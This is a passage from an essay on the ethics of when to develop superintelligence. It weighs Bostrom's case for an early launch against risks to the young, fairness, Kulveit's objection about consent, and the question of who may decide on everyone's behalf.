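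Counting future people doesn't always favour a longer wait, because humanity also faces engineered diseases and other dangers that superintelligence might help prevent. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay tends to make humanity safer if the risk from AI is high compared with other threats to human survival, and less safe if the risk from AI is comparatively low. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

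The two views differ mainly in the risk they attach to each year of waiting, which is the chance of dying that year for a person and the chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation that year for humanity. If the risk to civilisation were, for example, 0.1 per cent a year, and the risk from AI started at 20 per cent and fell by a tenth each year, it would be worth waiting 29 years, until the risk from AI had fallen to about 1 per cent.

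### Young and old

Individuals also differ in whether they should want to wait. If the risk is 20 per cent and a year's wait cuts it by two points, someone with a one in ten chance of dying that year loses eight points by waiting, so she should want an immediate launch. A healthy 20-year-old loses less than a tenth of a point and should want to wait. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and says people who are old, sick or poor generally have reason to want an earlier launch.

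Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would also favour an earlier launch, because many of them are ill or have little time left. One reply is that a person who has had 70 good years has already had a full life, unlike a child killed by a failed launch. Bostrom answers that extra years in old age seem less valuable mainly because old people are so often ill or lonely, which a successful launch might change. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year in return for excellent health.

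This shows that old people value their lives, but it doesn't answer the child's complaint. Even a risky launch raises the child's life expectancy compared with never launching, but launching now rather than waiting puts the child in greater danger, mainly for the benefit of people who can't wait. Imposing that extra danger would be hard to reconcile with Hansson's requirement that a system of risk-taking be fair and work to each person's advantage.

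Bostrom adds that old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. He thinks these concerns may roughly cancel out. They might, but a balance across the population wouldn't help a young person whose family would rather wait.

### A patient who hasn't consented

AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom's analogy between developing superintelligence and heart surgery ignores the patient's wishes and leaves the decision to a planner who adds up years of life. People may want their children to be happy, the world to continue or their surroundings to remain familiar, and the calculation includes none of these wishes. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes and noted that his paper discusses concern for relatives. But a heart patient can refuse surgery, and the paper doesn't say who may consent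 to developing superintelligence on everyone's behalf.

Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency if they reasonably believe it will save her life. Governments, unlike those doctors, could ask people what they want, and some would refuse. One commenter thought that only a minority would eagerly accept the chance to live for centuries, and that most societies view the idea negatively.

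A defender of launching can reply that a ban is imposed on people too. A launch affects everybody, so a dying woman who would gladly take the gamble can't take it alone, and either decision overrides somebody's wishes. Unanimous consent is therefore too much to ask. But a failed launch would kill people who would otherwise have lived for decades, while a ban would leave people to die of causes that nobody imposed on them. Savulescu's example of the infants relied on the same distinction between killing people and failing to save them. Anyone who accepts that distinction should demand more justification for a launch than for a delay.

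Someone who rejects that distinction still has to say who should decide. The heads of AI companies are less like patients than like surgeons who are paid only if they operate. Bostrom himself says that profit, glory and influence might lead some people to want superintelligence sooner than is good for everyone else. An elected government that had asked its citizens would have a better claim to decide, but it couldn't consent for people in other countries. Its citizens might also reject a gamble that would raise their life expectancy, just as a patient may refuse an operation that her doctor recommends.
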